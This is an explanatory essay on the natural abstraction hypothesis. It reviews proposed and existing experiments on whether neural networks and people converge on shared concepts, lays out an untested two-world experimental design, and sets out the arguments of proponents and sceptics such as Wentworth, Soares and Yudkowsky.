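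One concept, which involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material, seems not to have transferred at all. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but missed its move in a new one afterwards. The researchers suggest that people prioritize other principles, such as getting the king to safety early, and that this concept may need more examples.

That suggestion also appeals to limited learning. A follow-up could test it by giving players more examples and recording how quickly they improve. Some players would study AlphaZero's concepts, and others would study equally complex groups of positions picked out by random directions in its activity. If the players needed as many examples to learn AlphaZero's concepts as to learn the random groups, the third prediction would have failed for some of the most capable human learners.

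## Combining the controls in one experiment

Each control described so far removes one shared cause of agreement and leaves others in place. An experiment that varied data, architecture and objective together could measure how much agreement remains between networks that share none of them. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis have proposed several experiments since 2021, but few of those experiments made much progress.

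### Proposed experiments and what became of them

Wentworth originally proposed one type of experiment for each part of the hypothesis. The first two make up the direct test from the first section. An experimenter would simulate a realistic system, then check whether the information that reaches its distant parts fits into a small summary (abstractability) and whether people recognize that summary (human-compatibility). To test convergence, the experimenter would train a network in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for them inside the network.

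All three needed a way to compute which information travels far, and *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains why that was so hard. The direct method sums over every possible value of the system's random noise. In general this is a #P-complete problem, which is thought to be even harder than an NP-complete one. The answer can also be too large to write down. If 100 small patches of wood in a chair could each be in ten states, a full table of their joint probabilities would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

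Wentworth had a method that worked for linear systems and hoped to treat other systems as roughly linear within small regions. But the information that chaos erases depends on the system's large-scale path, which can't be seen from a small region. Wentworth then proved, in the Telephone Theorem, that information passing along a chain of parts is either conserved or lost in the long run. Looking for conserved quantities is easier than summing over all the noise. But Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit how much information survives, so it can't show that the summary is small.

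Wentworth later reported in *The Plan − 2022 Update* that efforts to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, "basically did not work". A search for "local" abstractions went better, but it used a small image-generating network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Wentworth had not written up the result.

*The Plan − 2024 Update* describes a more ambitious project, an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside an image generator. Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on it, but it did not work very well and they learned little from it. Wentworth said in a comment that it had worked about as well as the MNIST experiment, but that the goal was harder because they wanted to make specific changes, such as moving one person's head, rather than just move anything in some natural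 way. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics had also produced nothing notable. These failures are only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the algorithms may be at fault.

Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched another experiment on MNIST. They would train a model to estimate the probability of any image, then train a second network to summarize each image. The summary would start as a complete copy of the image, so the pixels would trivially be independent given the summary. Training would then shrink the summary while penalizing any dependence that reappeared between pixels. Ideally, only the digit and the style of handwriting would remain in the summary. As a second check, they would resample an image's pixels one at a time, each from its distribution given the others, and see whether the digit survived many rounds.

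They acknowledged serious problems. The penalty has 784 terms, one for each pixel, and might take too much computation. The model might assign high probability to images that don't look like digits. The summary might also contain the digit and style in a form that nobody could read, which would be hard to distinguish from failure. They offered the idea as inspiration and reported no results.

A LessWrong commenter suggested training networks to output variables that make their inputs independent, with a penalty for outputs that carry too much information. The experimenter could then check whether different networks, and human science, arrive at the same variables. The commenter reported no results. Success would show that natural latents exist and that a network can find them when trained to. It wouldn't show that ordinary networks use them, but it would give experimenters specific variables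 to look for in those networks.

Researchers with other aims have run experiments close to Wentworth's third type. Park's city map is one, since the experimenter knew the coordinates in advance. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* reported another, and also found that parts can sometimes be swapped between good predictors. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth described another version, in which researchers train networks on images or video of physical systems, repeat this with a few architectures and datasets, and look for convergence. Wentworth called this area "wide open".

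### Crossing three factors

In the closest existing study, Mahner and colleagues varied the factors one at a time. Besides comparing architectures, they compared seven networks with the same architecture and objective but different web datasets. These networks differed less in how widely their dimensions were shared than seven networks chosen at random. Objectives mattered more in a comparison of 23 networks with the same design and training images, where the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in sharing. Networks trained to recognize objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions.

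An experiment that changes only one factor at a time can't show the effect of changing two together. Suppose agreement is 0.90 between networks that differ only in seed, and 0.85 if either the data or the architecture also differs. Changing both might lower it to 0.80, or to 0.40 if sharing either one is enough to keep the networks alike.

The following design is illustrative, and nobody has run it. It crosses two data sources, two architectures and two objectives, giving eight combinations, or cells. With five seeds in each cell, there are 40 networks and 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs.

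| What the two networks share | Pairs | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and objective | 80 | The effect of the seed alone |
| Architecture and objective | 100 | The effect of changing the data source |
| Data and objective | 100 | The effect of changing the architecture |
| Data and architecture | 100 | The effect of changing the objective |
| Only one of the three | 300 | Whether two changes together matter more than each would suggest |
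| None of the three | 100 | Agreement that these three factors can't explain |

The networks learn about a simple artificial world, the *shared world*. It has five sealed boxes, each with 60 gas molecules in its left half and 60 in its right. In each snapshot, every box is hot or cold with equal probability. Each molecule's velocity along the box follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in a cold box or 2 in a hot one. Each box's temperature is very nearly a natural latent, for two reasons. The molecules' velocities are independent once the temperature is known, and inferring the temperature from the 60 molecules in either half gives the wrong answer only about once in 10,000 snapshots.

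Every network sees the left halves of all five boxes. The factors are:

- **Data source:** One source records velocities. The other records each molecule's position at two moments, and uses different snapshots.
- **Architecture:** One is a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The other is a transformer that treats each molecule as a token.
- **Objective:** One is to predict the speed of each molecule in the right halves. The other is to judge whether a set of left halves and a set of right halves come from the same snapshot.

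Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, argue that such a test needs conditions to ensure that the representation isn't a trivial consequence of the data or task. Here, the temperature isn't a target in either objective, and no linear map can recover it from the recordings, because heat changes the spread of the velocities but leaves their average at zero. A random nonlinear layer might still make the temperature linearly recoverable, so the experimenter also needs untrained networks as a baseline.

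### A second world without the abstraction

Even the 100 pairs that share none of the three factors have other things in common. For instance, all the networks learn by gradient descent, and the optimizer theorem shows that this can be enough to align some networks. The experimenter can't remove all the common causes, but can keep them and remove the natural abstractions instead.

An early study, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, did something similar with labels. It trained five networks on correctly labelled photographs and five on the same photographs with a single set of randomly reassigned labels. Early layers were as similar within one group as within the other, but later layers were much more similar among the networks trained on correct labels. The networks with random labels resembled one another no more than they resembled the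 other group. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that memorize the same random labels still differ substantially on new images.

These results suggest that networks agree more when there is a real pattern to learn. But random labels leave the photographs unchanged, which may be why the early layers still agreed. Random labels also prevent networks from doing better than chance on new images, so the networks may disagree because they lack capability rather than because the abstraction is missing. A better control would be a world that networks can learn to predict but can't summarize.

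The *scrambled world* works like the paired world in the section on objectives. Boxes no longer have temperatures. Instead, each molecule on the left has one partner on the right, and each of these 300 pairs is hot or cold independently of the others. The partners stay the same in every snapshot, so networks can learn them. Each molecule has the same distribution of velocities as before, and the velocities of different molecules are still uncorrelated. The two sides share about 5.2 bits of information, close to the 5 bits in the shared world. But networks have no summary to find, because one molecule's velocity identifies its pair as hot or cold only 66% of the time.

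The links between partners have to be weak. Chan, Lang and Jenner described a system that contains every variable exactly twice, so all its information counts as redundant. If partners had identical velocities, the full list of velocities on the left would satisfy both natural latent conditions, and the scrambled world would be useless as a control.

Two networks with enough units could still learn similar representations in the scrambled world by tracking all 300 links. The experimenter should therefore take each network's activity in the last layer before the output, reduce it to only the ten directions in which it varies most, and compare the results with CKA.

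Ten directions are more than enough to encode five temperatures. But if two networks in the scrambled world encode all 300 links equally strongly, their ten strongest directions will be arbitrary, and CKA between them will average about 10/300, or 0.03. A much higher score would mean that something other than a natural abstraction had caused both networks to have similar strongest directions. For example, a transformer and a fully connected network might both give more weight to molecules near the start of the list. Networks trained on the same data might give more weight to links that happen to look strong in that data.

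The second world is therefore the decisive control. If agreement there is as strong as in the shared world, natural abstractions can't be causing it, and whatever bias is causing it could also explain the agreement in the shared world. The experimenter can run this test without knowing what the bias is.

Experimenters should fix the number of directions to remove and the similarity measure in advance, because someone who chose them afterwards could report either a fall or a rise in similarity. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), a study of networks on astronomical data, removed the five strongest directions and found that CKA fell but the neighbor score rose to 128% of its baseline.

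### Setting the marks

The first mark is for capability, because the two worlds aren't equally easy to predict. In the shared world, the left side provides about 0.13 bits of information about the velocity of any one molecule on the right, compared with only 0.017 bits in the scrambled world. Matching the worlds on this too would defeat the purpose, since a redundant quantity is useful for predicting many parts at once.

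The experimenter can calculate the best possible performance in each world and set the pass mark relative to that. For example, every network must achieve at least 90% of the possible improvement over guessing, both on new snapshots and on 20 further questions chosen before training, such as whether a particular molecule will exceed a given speed or which of two groups will have more energy. A simple classifier fitted to the network's activity answers these questions. They are a modest test of general capability, which Wentworth requires before disagreement counts against the hypothesis. If fewer than four networks in a cell reach the pass mark, the experimenter trains them for longer or enlarges them, and gives no verdict until at least four pass.

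The remaining marks apply to the 100 pairs that share none of the three factors, with CKA calibrated by shuffling:

- **Pass:** Agreement is at least 0.6 in the shared world and at least 0.3 higher than in the scrambled world. Removing the directions that encode the temperatures also cuts it by at least half.
- **Fail:** Agreement in the shared world is at most 0.2.
- **No verdict:** Anything else.

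The last condition for a pass tests whether the temperatures account for the networks' agreement. In the astronomy study, a linear adjustment for brightness, color and redshift left about 97% of the neighbor score, so those three quantities explained very little of the agreement. If removing the temperatures had as little effect in this experiment, the agreement would come from something else.

The marks should apply to the whole margin of error. To estimate it, the experimenter resamples networks instead of pairs:

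1. Draw five networks at random from each cell, allowing repeats.
2. Average the agreement over the relevant pairs, leaving out any pair made up of a network and its own copy.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, separately for each world, and also record the difference between the worlds.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With only five networks per cell it will be too narrow, so widen it by a factor of √(5/4), or about 1.12.

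Agreement counts as passing a mark only if this whole range passes it. Resampling pairs would give too narrow a range, for the reason given in the section on retraining. Wu and Khosla calculated their error bars over pairs of 16 language models, so the bars could be too narrow by a factor of up to √15, or nearly four. Mahner and colleagues resampled whole networks. Their ranking of networks hardly changed when they kept only a fifth of them (a correlation of 0.97), but changed more when they left out whole families (0.83).

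### Four possible outcomes

The numbers below are invented. "Same" means pairs that differ only in seed, and "different" means pairs that share none of the three factors.

| Outcome | Shared world: same / different | Scrambled world: same / different | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.05 | Pass, if the agreement is about temperature |
| **B** | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.80 | No verdict |
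| **C** | 0.90 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.05 | Fail |
| **D** | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.05 | Fail |

In **Outcome A**, which the hypothesis predicts, networks agree where a natural abstraction exists, whatever their data source, architecture or objective, and hardly agree where none does. How much this should raise belief in the hypothesis depends on how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were false. In a world with only five temperatures to learn, networks that predict well have little else to agree on. If Outcome A had a probability of 0.95 with the hypothesis true and 0.8 with it false, it would raise belief from 50% to only 54%.

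**Outcome B** would cast the most doubt on much of the published evidence. A study without the second world would report strong agreement between very different networks and probably count it as support for the hypothesis. With the second world, we can see that the networks would have agreed anyway. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the networks may also be using the temperatures. The next step would be to vary what all 40 networks still share, starting with the optimizer.

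In **outcome C**, agreement depends on what the networks share, and the intermediate pairs show which factor matters. If agreement stayed near 0.90 whenever two networks had the same objective and dropped whenever they didn't, the objective would be the likely cause. A defender of the hypothesis could say that both objectives were too narrow. If so, agreement should recover when each network learns several tasks, as it did in Park's work on cities.

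**Outcome D** is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, since even networks trained in the same way differ. For both this outcome and outcome C, the experimenter should still check whether a simple map can recover the temperatures from every network. If it can, the networks share the information, and only the stronger claim about how they represent it has failed. If capable networks contained no recoverable trace of the temperatures, the weaker claim would fail as well.

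### What the design cannot cover

A pass would support only the convergence part of the hypothesis. The programmer put the temperatures into the shared world, so the experiment can't show that the real world contains such summaries. The experiment also can't show that networks keep the five temperatures separate, as claim 1b requires, because CKA ignores rotations. The particle simulation suggested in the section on objectives would be a harder test, but its scrambled counterpart would also be harder to build, because the experimenter would have to remove summaries that nobody had yet identified.

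The experiment also has only two options for each factor, so the 100 pairs of networks that share none of the three factors come from only four pairs of training recipes. Resampling networks shows how the result might change with new seeds, but not with a third architecture or a new objective.

The most serious gap is that all 40 learners are neural networks trained by gradient descent. *An Ontology of Representations* attributes convergence to the human scale of the data, its human origin, and the inductive biases that networks share, such as a bias toward simple and smooth solutions. The design varies some of those biases, but both architectures may favor smooth solutions. The second world can reveal a bias that produces agreement about anything, but not one that helps neural networks find temperature in particular and that other kinds of learner lack.

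Testing for that requires other kinds of learners. Networks optimized by an evolutionary algorithm and collections of decision trees could learn from the same snapshots, and the experimenter could compare which snapshots each learner treats as similar. People could watch the molecules as moving dots and judge which displays are most alike, though they would already know about fast and slow movement from everyday life. Raising an animal without that experience is hardly possible, and any animal that can see the dots has a visual system shaped by the same physical world. Agreement with these other learners would be stronger evidence than agreement among the 40 networks. Disagreement would be harder to explain, because the learners would differ from those networks in more ways than the experimenter could vary one at a time.

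## How proponents and sceptics read the same results

Nobody has yet run the two-world experiment from the previous section, so views on the natural abstraction hypothesis rest on weaker evidence. Proponents and sceptics often cite the same results and mostly accept the measurements, but they disagree about what was measured.

### Four disputed findings

After calibration, vision and language models still agree on which scenes are most alike, and better models agree more. Proponents say the hypothesis predicts this, since networks trained on very different data about the same scenes come to group them similarly. Sceptics reply that the agreement may only reflect the habits of the people who chose and captioned the scenes. The two sides differ on whether captioned photographs are a fair sample of the world. For now the sceptics have the better case, because the closest thing to a test without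 everyday captions, the comparison of galaxy images with spectra, found agreement that was well above chance but very small.

The second finding is that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. A sceptic can say it's premature to talk about a discrete set of features common to many minds when one network doesn't yield the same set twice. A proponent attributes the mismatch to the autoencoders. In GPT-2, the features that did recur mattered more to the model's predictions, and few features recurred when the network was untrained. The disagreement is about whether an autoencoder's features are the network's own units. But a proponent who rejects autoencoder evidence here can't then rely on the features that autoencoders matched between two companies' embedding models.

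Park's city networks arranged the map similarly even when they had no task in common. Wentworth had named divergence between learners with different goals as a canonical result that would falsify the hypothesis, and these networks could have diverged but didn't. A sceptic will point out that networks trained on only one task did diverge, and that every task depended on the same two coordinates. Proponents and sceptics disagree about whether nearly every task in the real world likewise depends on the same few quantities.

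Finally, Usama and Chang found that untrained language models resembled one another more than trained ones did. A sceptic concludes that much of the reported convergence comes from architecture. A proponent answers that networks with random weights have no abstractions, so a high similarity score between such networks isn't measuring abstractions. Similarity before training is probably a different kind of thing from similarity after it, since untrained networks seem to match texts only by their wording. But anyone who gives the proponent's answer also has to give up the positive results that rest on raw CKA.

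### Wentworth's private evidence

In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that no major experiments had been done almost two years after Wentworth announced the project. Testing the hypothesis had been the original reason for developing the theory, and Wentworth had sounded optimistic three times in 2021 about running experiments soon. Chan, Lang and Jenner also warned readers not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for most of the key claims.

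Wentworth conceded in reply that the theory didn't yet cover how learners encode abstractions, that it dealt mainly with infinite limits, and that an earlier statement that small summaries were "basically proven" had been overexcited. But Wentworth still claimed to have lots of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, some of it in a form that outsiders couldn't assess. The open questions were about the details, where it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. Wentworth cited a general warning that researchers are often not measuring what they think they are.

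That is a sensible way to choose one's own research, but it gives other people very little evidence, because nobody can estimate how probable an observation would be under the rival hypothesis without knowing what the observation was. Outsiders can only ask how reliable Wentworth's confidence has been, and he has been overconfident about this project's progress. The warning about measurement applies at least as much to informal impressions as to experiments.

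In his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth put the probability that AI systems will use concepts fundamentally alien to ours at about 10–20%. In an earlier comment, he gave a probability of at least 85% that the hypothesis is true and the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure that human values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they vary so much between cultures.

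### Soares's review

Nate Soares wanted Wentworth's work to succeed when he reviewed it, and had independently pursued the same idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit. For Soares, the idea's appeal comes from the gas example. Even a superintelligence would have to use the gas's energy, or something equivalent, to predict its behaviour, unless it could simulate every molecule exactly. The hope is that concepts such as "tree" and "window" are a little like that.

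One of Soares's two main objections to the mathematics was that a central theorem worked only for infinitely many variables, whereas any real set of objects, such as the world's windows, is finite. Chan, Lang and Jenner made a related point using the example of a gear. Its rotation matters to someone a few feet away but is lost in noise in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance can miss the abstraction people use. The newer theorem of Wentworth and Lorell largely answers this objection because it applies to two finite parts of a system and bounds the error.

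The second objection is harder to meet. Another theorem described what follows if a short summary captures everything an observation reveals about the shared information. Soares replied that the theorem doesn't explain why such summaries exist so often or how to find them. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. The newer theorem doesn't close the gap, because it also starts from latent variables that already meet its conditions.

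Soares also predicted that if we relax the definition enough to include windows, there will be a great many natural abstractions, and which ones a mind uses will depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. The evidence so far is mixed. Mahner and colleagues found no clear effect of architecture among vision networks but a large effect of objective, and Park's networks became more alike once each had several tasks.

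### Yudkowsky's partial acceptance

Wentworth guessed in his post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares worked, basically rejects the hypothesis. He quoted an earlier statement in which Yudkowsky, using the language model GPT-3 as his example, called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". That statement now looks too strong, because researchers have found many readable features in language models, such as the one for Supreme Court citations. The usual objection that these networks learned from human text doesn't defend the statement, since GPT-3 did too.

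Yudkowsky's reply to the post was more moderate. Yudkowsky expects some overlap between an AI's concepts and ours when they only serve to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. The expected overlap is smaller for concepts tied to action, and much smaller still for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand", because what is easy depends on who is trying. Yudkowsky also counts human values as reflective. When someone asked for more examples, one answer listed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective.

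In a later comment, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" the way people do, though it might still need the concept to predict people. So he and Yudkowsky are closer on physical concepts than the post suggests. Most of the experiments therefore provide limited evidence about their dispute, because they deal with gases, galaxies, molecules and city maps, where Yudkowsky already expects some overlap. A critic of *The Plan − 2025 Update* raised the same issue with "love" and "humor", which may be natural for people but much less so for an AI with a different kind of mind.

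One commenter on the 2024 post rejects the hypothesis but still expects powerful AI to understand people well. The commenter argues that human concepts produce some prediction error, so a system that makes far fewer errors must use different concepts. It could still work out how people see things, much as a physicist can reason about a mistaken theory. On this view, advanced networks could also converge with one another, so agreement between networks doesn't count against it. The test would be whether networks' concepts become less like human ones as the networks overtake people at prediction.

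### Useful or unique?

Some of the disagreement goes away once people say which of two claims they mean. John Maxwell, an early commenter on Wentworth's project, distinguished a *useful* abstraction hypothesis from a *unique* one. The useful version holds that small summaries are good enough for many predictions. The unique version adds that each thing has only one natural summary, so people and AI systems will end up with the same one.

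Maxwell accepted the first and doubted the second. People have nearly identical brains, yet languages, cultures and academic fields divide things up differently, and rival schools persist within a single science. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and we may likewise lack some concept that a future AI will find obvious. Maxwell was optimistic about alignment anyway. If the number of useful abstractions is manageable, developers could have an AI learn many of them and then search for the ones that match ours.

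Wentworth answered that learners can choose different abstractions as long as they choose from a discrete set. In a scatter plot with six clumps of points in two rows of three, one algorithm may find six clusters, another the two rows, and a third the three columns. Their boundaries will differ slightly, but no smooth series of clusterings leads from six groups to two. Another commenter wasn't convinced, and compared concepts to a palette of 100 colors chosen to compress a picture. The commenter suggested that concepts, too, should shift a little with every small change in a learner's values, senses or training.

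Which picture is right varies from case to case, depending on whether the things in question form clumps. Animal species mostly do, while the colors in a sunset don't. Maxwell's search needs little more than sub-claim 1a, that learners draw on one fairly small pool. The unique version also needs 1b and 1c. Much of the published evidence consists of shared neighborhoods and successful linear maps, which can't distinguish between the two versions.

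### How much do people's concepts differ?

Both sides also use humans as a test case. If the hypothesis holds anywhere, it should hold among members of one species who live in the same country and speak the same language.

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested this with 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions of the form "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and people's answers were fairly stable, matching in 88% of cases.

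A statistical model then sorted people into groups that answered alike. It could put everyone in one group and was biased toward fewer groups. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The chance that two random people had the same variant was between 14% and 70% for animals, and between 13% and 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finch is smart, and the numbers of variants were similar.

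Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, with a range from 33% to 62% across concepts. That figure is hard to interpret. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people will agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is never less than one half. Simple agreement therefore can't average 33%, and the number of variants is the better evidence.

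A sceptic can fairly say that if Americans don't share one concept of a finch, we shouldn't expect an AI to share theirs. A proponent can answer that people in the study disagreed about what finches resemble, not about which birds are finches. Resemblance depends on which attributes a person has in mind. A penguin is like a chicken because it has feathers and like a whale because it swims. Similarly, vision and language models can match on which things are alike but differ on how alike they are.

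The groups also don't show whether concepts are discrete. The model describes people in terms of groups, so it would have produced groups even if people's opinions varied smoothly.

The yes-or-no answers could be used to test Yudkowsky's distinction. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but they split on whether seals are graceful, which depends more on the person judging. One example can't establish a pattern, but someone could rate all 105 animal features in the study by how much they depend on the judge, and check whether people disagree more about the features with higher ratings.

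People also had little idea how much they differed. Over most of the range of actual agreement, they expected about two thirds of others to agree with them. This weakens the proponents' informal evidence, because a conversation can seem to go smoothly even when the speakers' concepts don't match.

Shared words are also a confound. *Mind Melds* (2024) reports that verbal labels make people's representations more alike. For example, people who sort colors by the same names will group the blues together, so their arrangements will be more similar than those of people who don't rely on names. The participants in the finch study had the same words and still differed, so people without a common language might differ more.

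A case from navigation supports the same reading. Traditional Polynesian navigators kept track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators, in turn, found it very hard to understand maps drawn from above. Both groups were dealing with the same ocean but had different tools. Outsiders eventually worked out the method, as they did with the honeybees' dance, but this supports claim 1c at most.

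### Learning from a few examples, or without sight and hearing

Proponents' best evidence from humans is how fast people learn words. Wentworth argues that a listener can work out what a new word means from a few examples only if there are far fewer plausible meanings than logically possible ones. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide a hundred animals into members and non-members of a category, and three labelled examples still leave 2⁹⁷. A child who uses "bird" correctly after three examples must have ruled out nearly all of these before seeing the examples.

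People have a strong bias towards some categories. Fast learning among people can't show whether that bias reflects the world or the human brain, because they all have human brains. The finch study suggests a further limit, which is that a few examples may be enough to teach which animals a word covers without teaching everything the speaker associates with it.

Deaf-blind people provide a control for shared senses. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* claimed that deaf-blind people can handle all the abstractions that other people can, and mentioned Helen Keller, who learned to speak without sight or hearing. The commenter cited no study and allowed that the inner representation might be different. If the claim is right, it is good evidence that many concepts don't depend on particular senses. But Keller had a human brain and human teachers, so her case doesn't control for those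 shared causes.

### Do proponents keep changing the claim?

Harwood pointed out to defenders of the hypothesis that many systems don't share abstractions, and complained that they would agree, then move on to another part of the hypothesis without counting this as evidence against it.

This charge is mostly unfair to Wentworth. Chan, Lang and Jenner described the claim about a discrete set in 2023, and the allowance for people who have never seen snow was also in place by then, so neither was a response to Harwood's 2024 examples. Wentworth also named an observation that would count against the hypothesis. But the set of learners it covers has changed. Wentworth first said he wasn't sure which systems belonged, then proposed systems shaped by local selection pressures, and later required fairly general capabilities. Each step excluded some possible counterexamples.

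The complaint is fairer when applied to defenders as a group. Under Harwood's post, Wentworth defended a discrete set of abstractions. Someone else said that the environment accounts for more of the convergence than the learners' similarities do. A third person described the hypothesis as the claim that certain mathematical assumptions lead to convergence and apply to AI systems. These are three different hypotheses, and evidence against one needn't affect the others. Harwood suggested that people stop using the name for a while and each say what they believe about the world.

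### Do sceptics ask for too much?

Proponents complain, sometimes rightly, that sceptics demand kinds of agreement the hypothesis doesn't predict. It doesn't predict that single neurons will match across random seeds, that two networks will put the same distance between their representations of a cat and a dog, or that a spider will have the concept of a country. The finding that only 1.3% of neurons in GPT-2 match across seeds therefore doesn't refute it.

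Sceptics who ask for shared internal structure are asking for what Wentworth claimed. When an early reader suggested testing whether learners give the same predictions and advice, Wentworth answered that the hypothesis is specifically about the structures that systems use internally. The theorems guarantee only shared information, which wouldn't help people read an AI's concepts if nobody could translate it. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a quantity scrambled by a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse.

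### Which positions could turn out to be wrong

Both sides make some claims that an experiment could refute and some that it couldn't. Harwood offered, half in jest, to take any abstraction and design a system that lacks it. This is always possible, because a system with poor enough senses or a narrow enough task will lack almost any abstraction, so it doesn't threaten the hypothesis. The claim that at least *some* natural abstractions exist is nearly as hard to refute, because it needs only one good example, and defenders cite examples such as the counting numbers.

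| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| **Wentworth:** general learners with different goals use the same abstractions. | Equally capable learners in one environment use different ones. |
| **Wentworth:** there is already strong evidence for a rough version. | Nothing that outsiders can check, while the evidence stays private. |
| **Chan, Lang and Jenner:** the theorems don't support most of the key claims. | A proof that small summaries must exist in systems like ours. |
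| **Soares:** which abstractions a mind uses depends heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. | Learners that differ in all three use mostly the same ones. |
| **Yudkowsky:** overlap with human concepts shrinks from prediction to action to reflection. | AI systems match people on reflective concepts as well as on physical ones. |
| **Commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post:** much better prediction requires concepts unlike ours. | Systems that far outperform people at prediction still use human concepts. |
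| **Harwood:** convergence comes almost entirely from similarities between the learners. | Very different learners in one world agree about as well as similar ones. |
| **Harwood:** for any abstraction, someone could design a system that lacks it. | Nothing. |
| **Maxwell:** useful abstractions are few enough to search. | The number keeps growing as experimenters add learners. |
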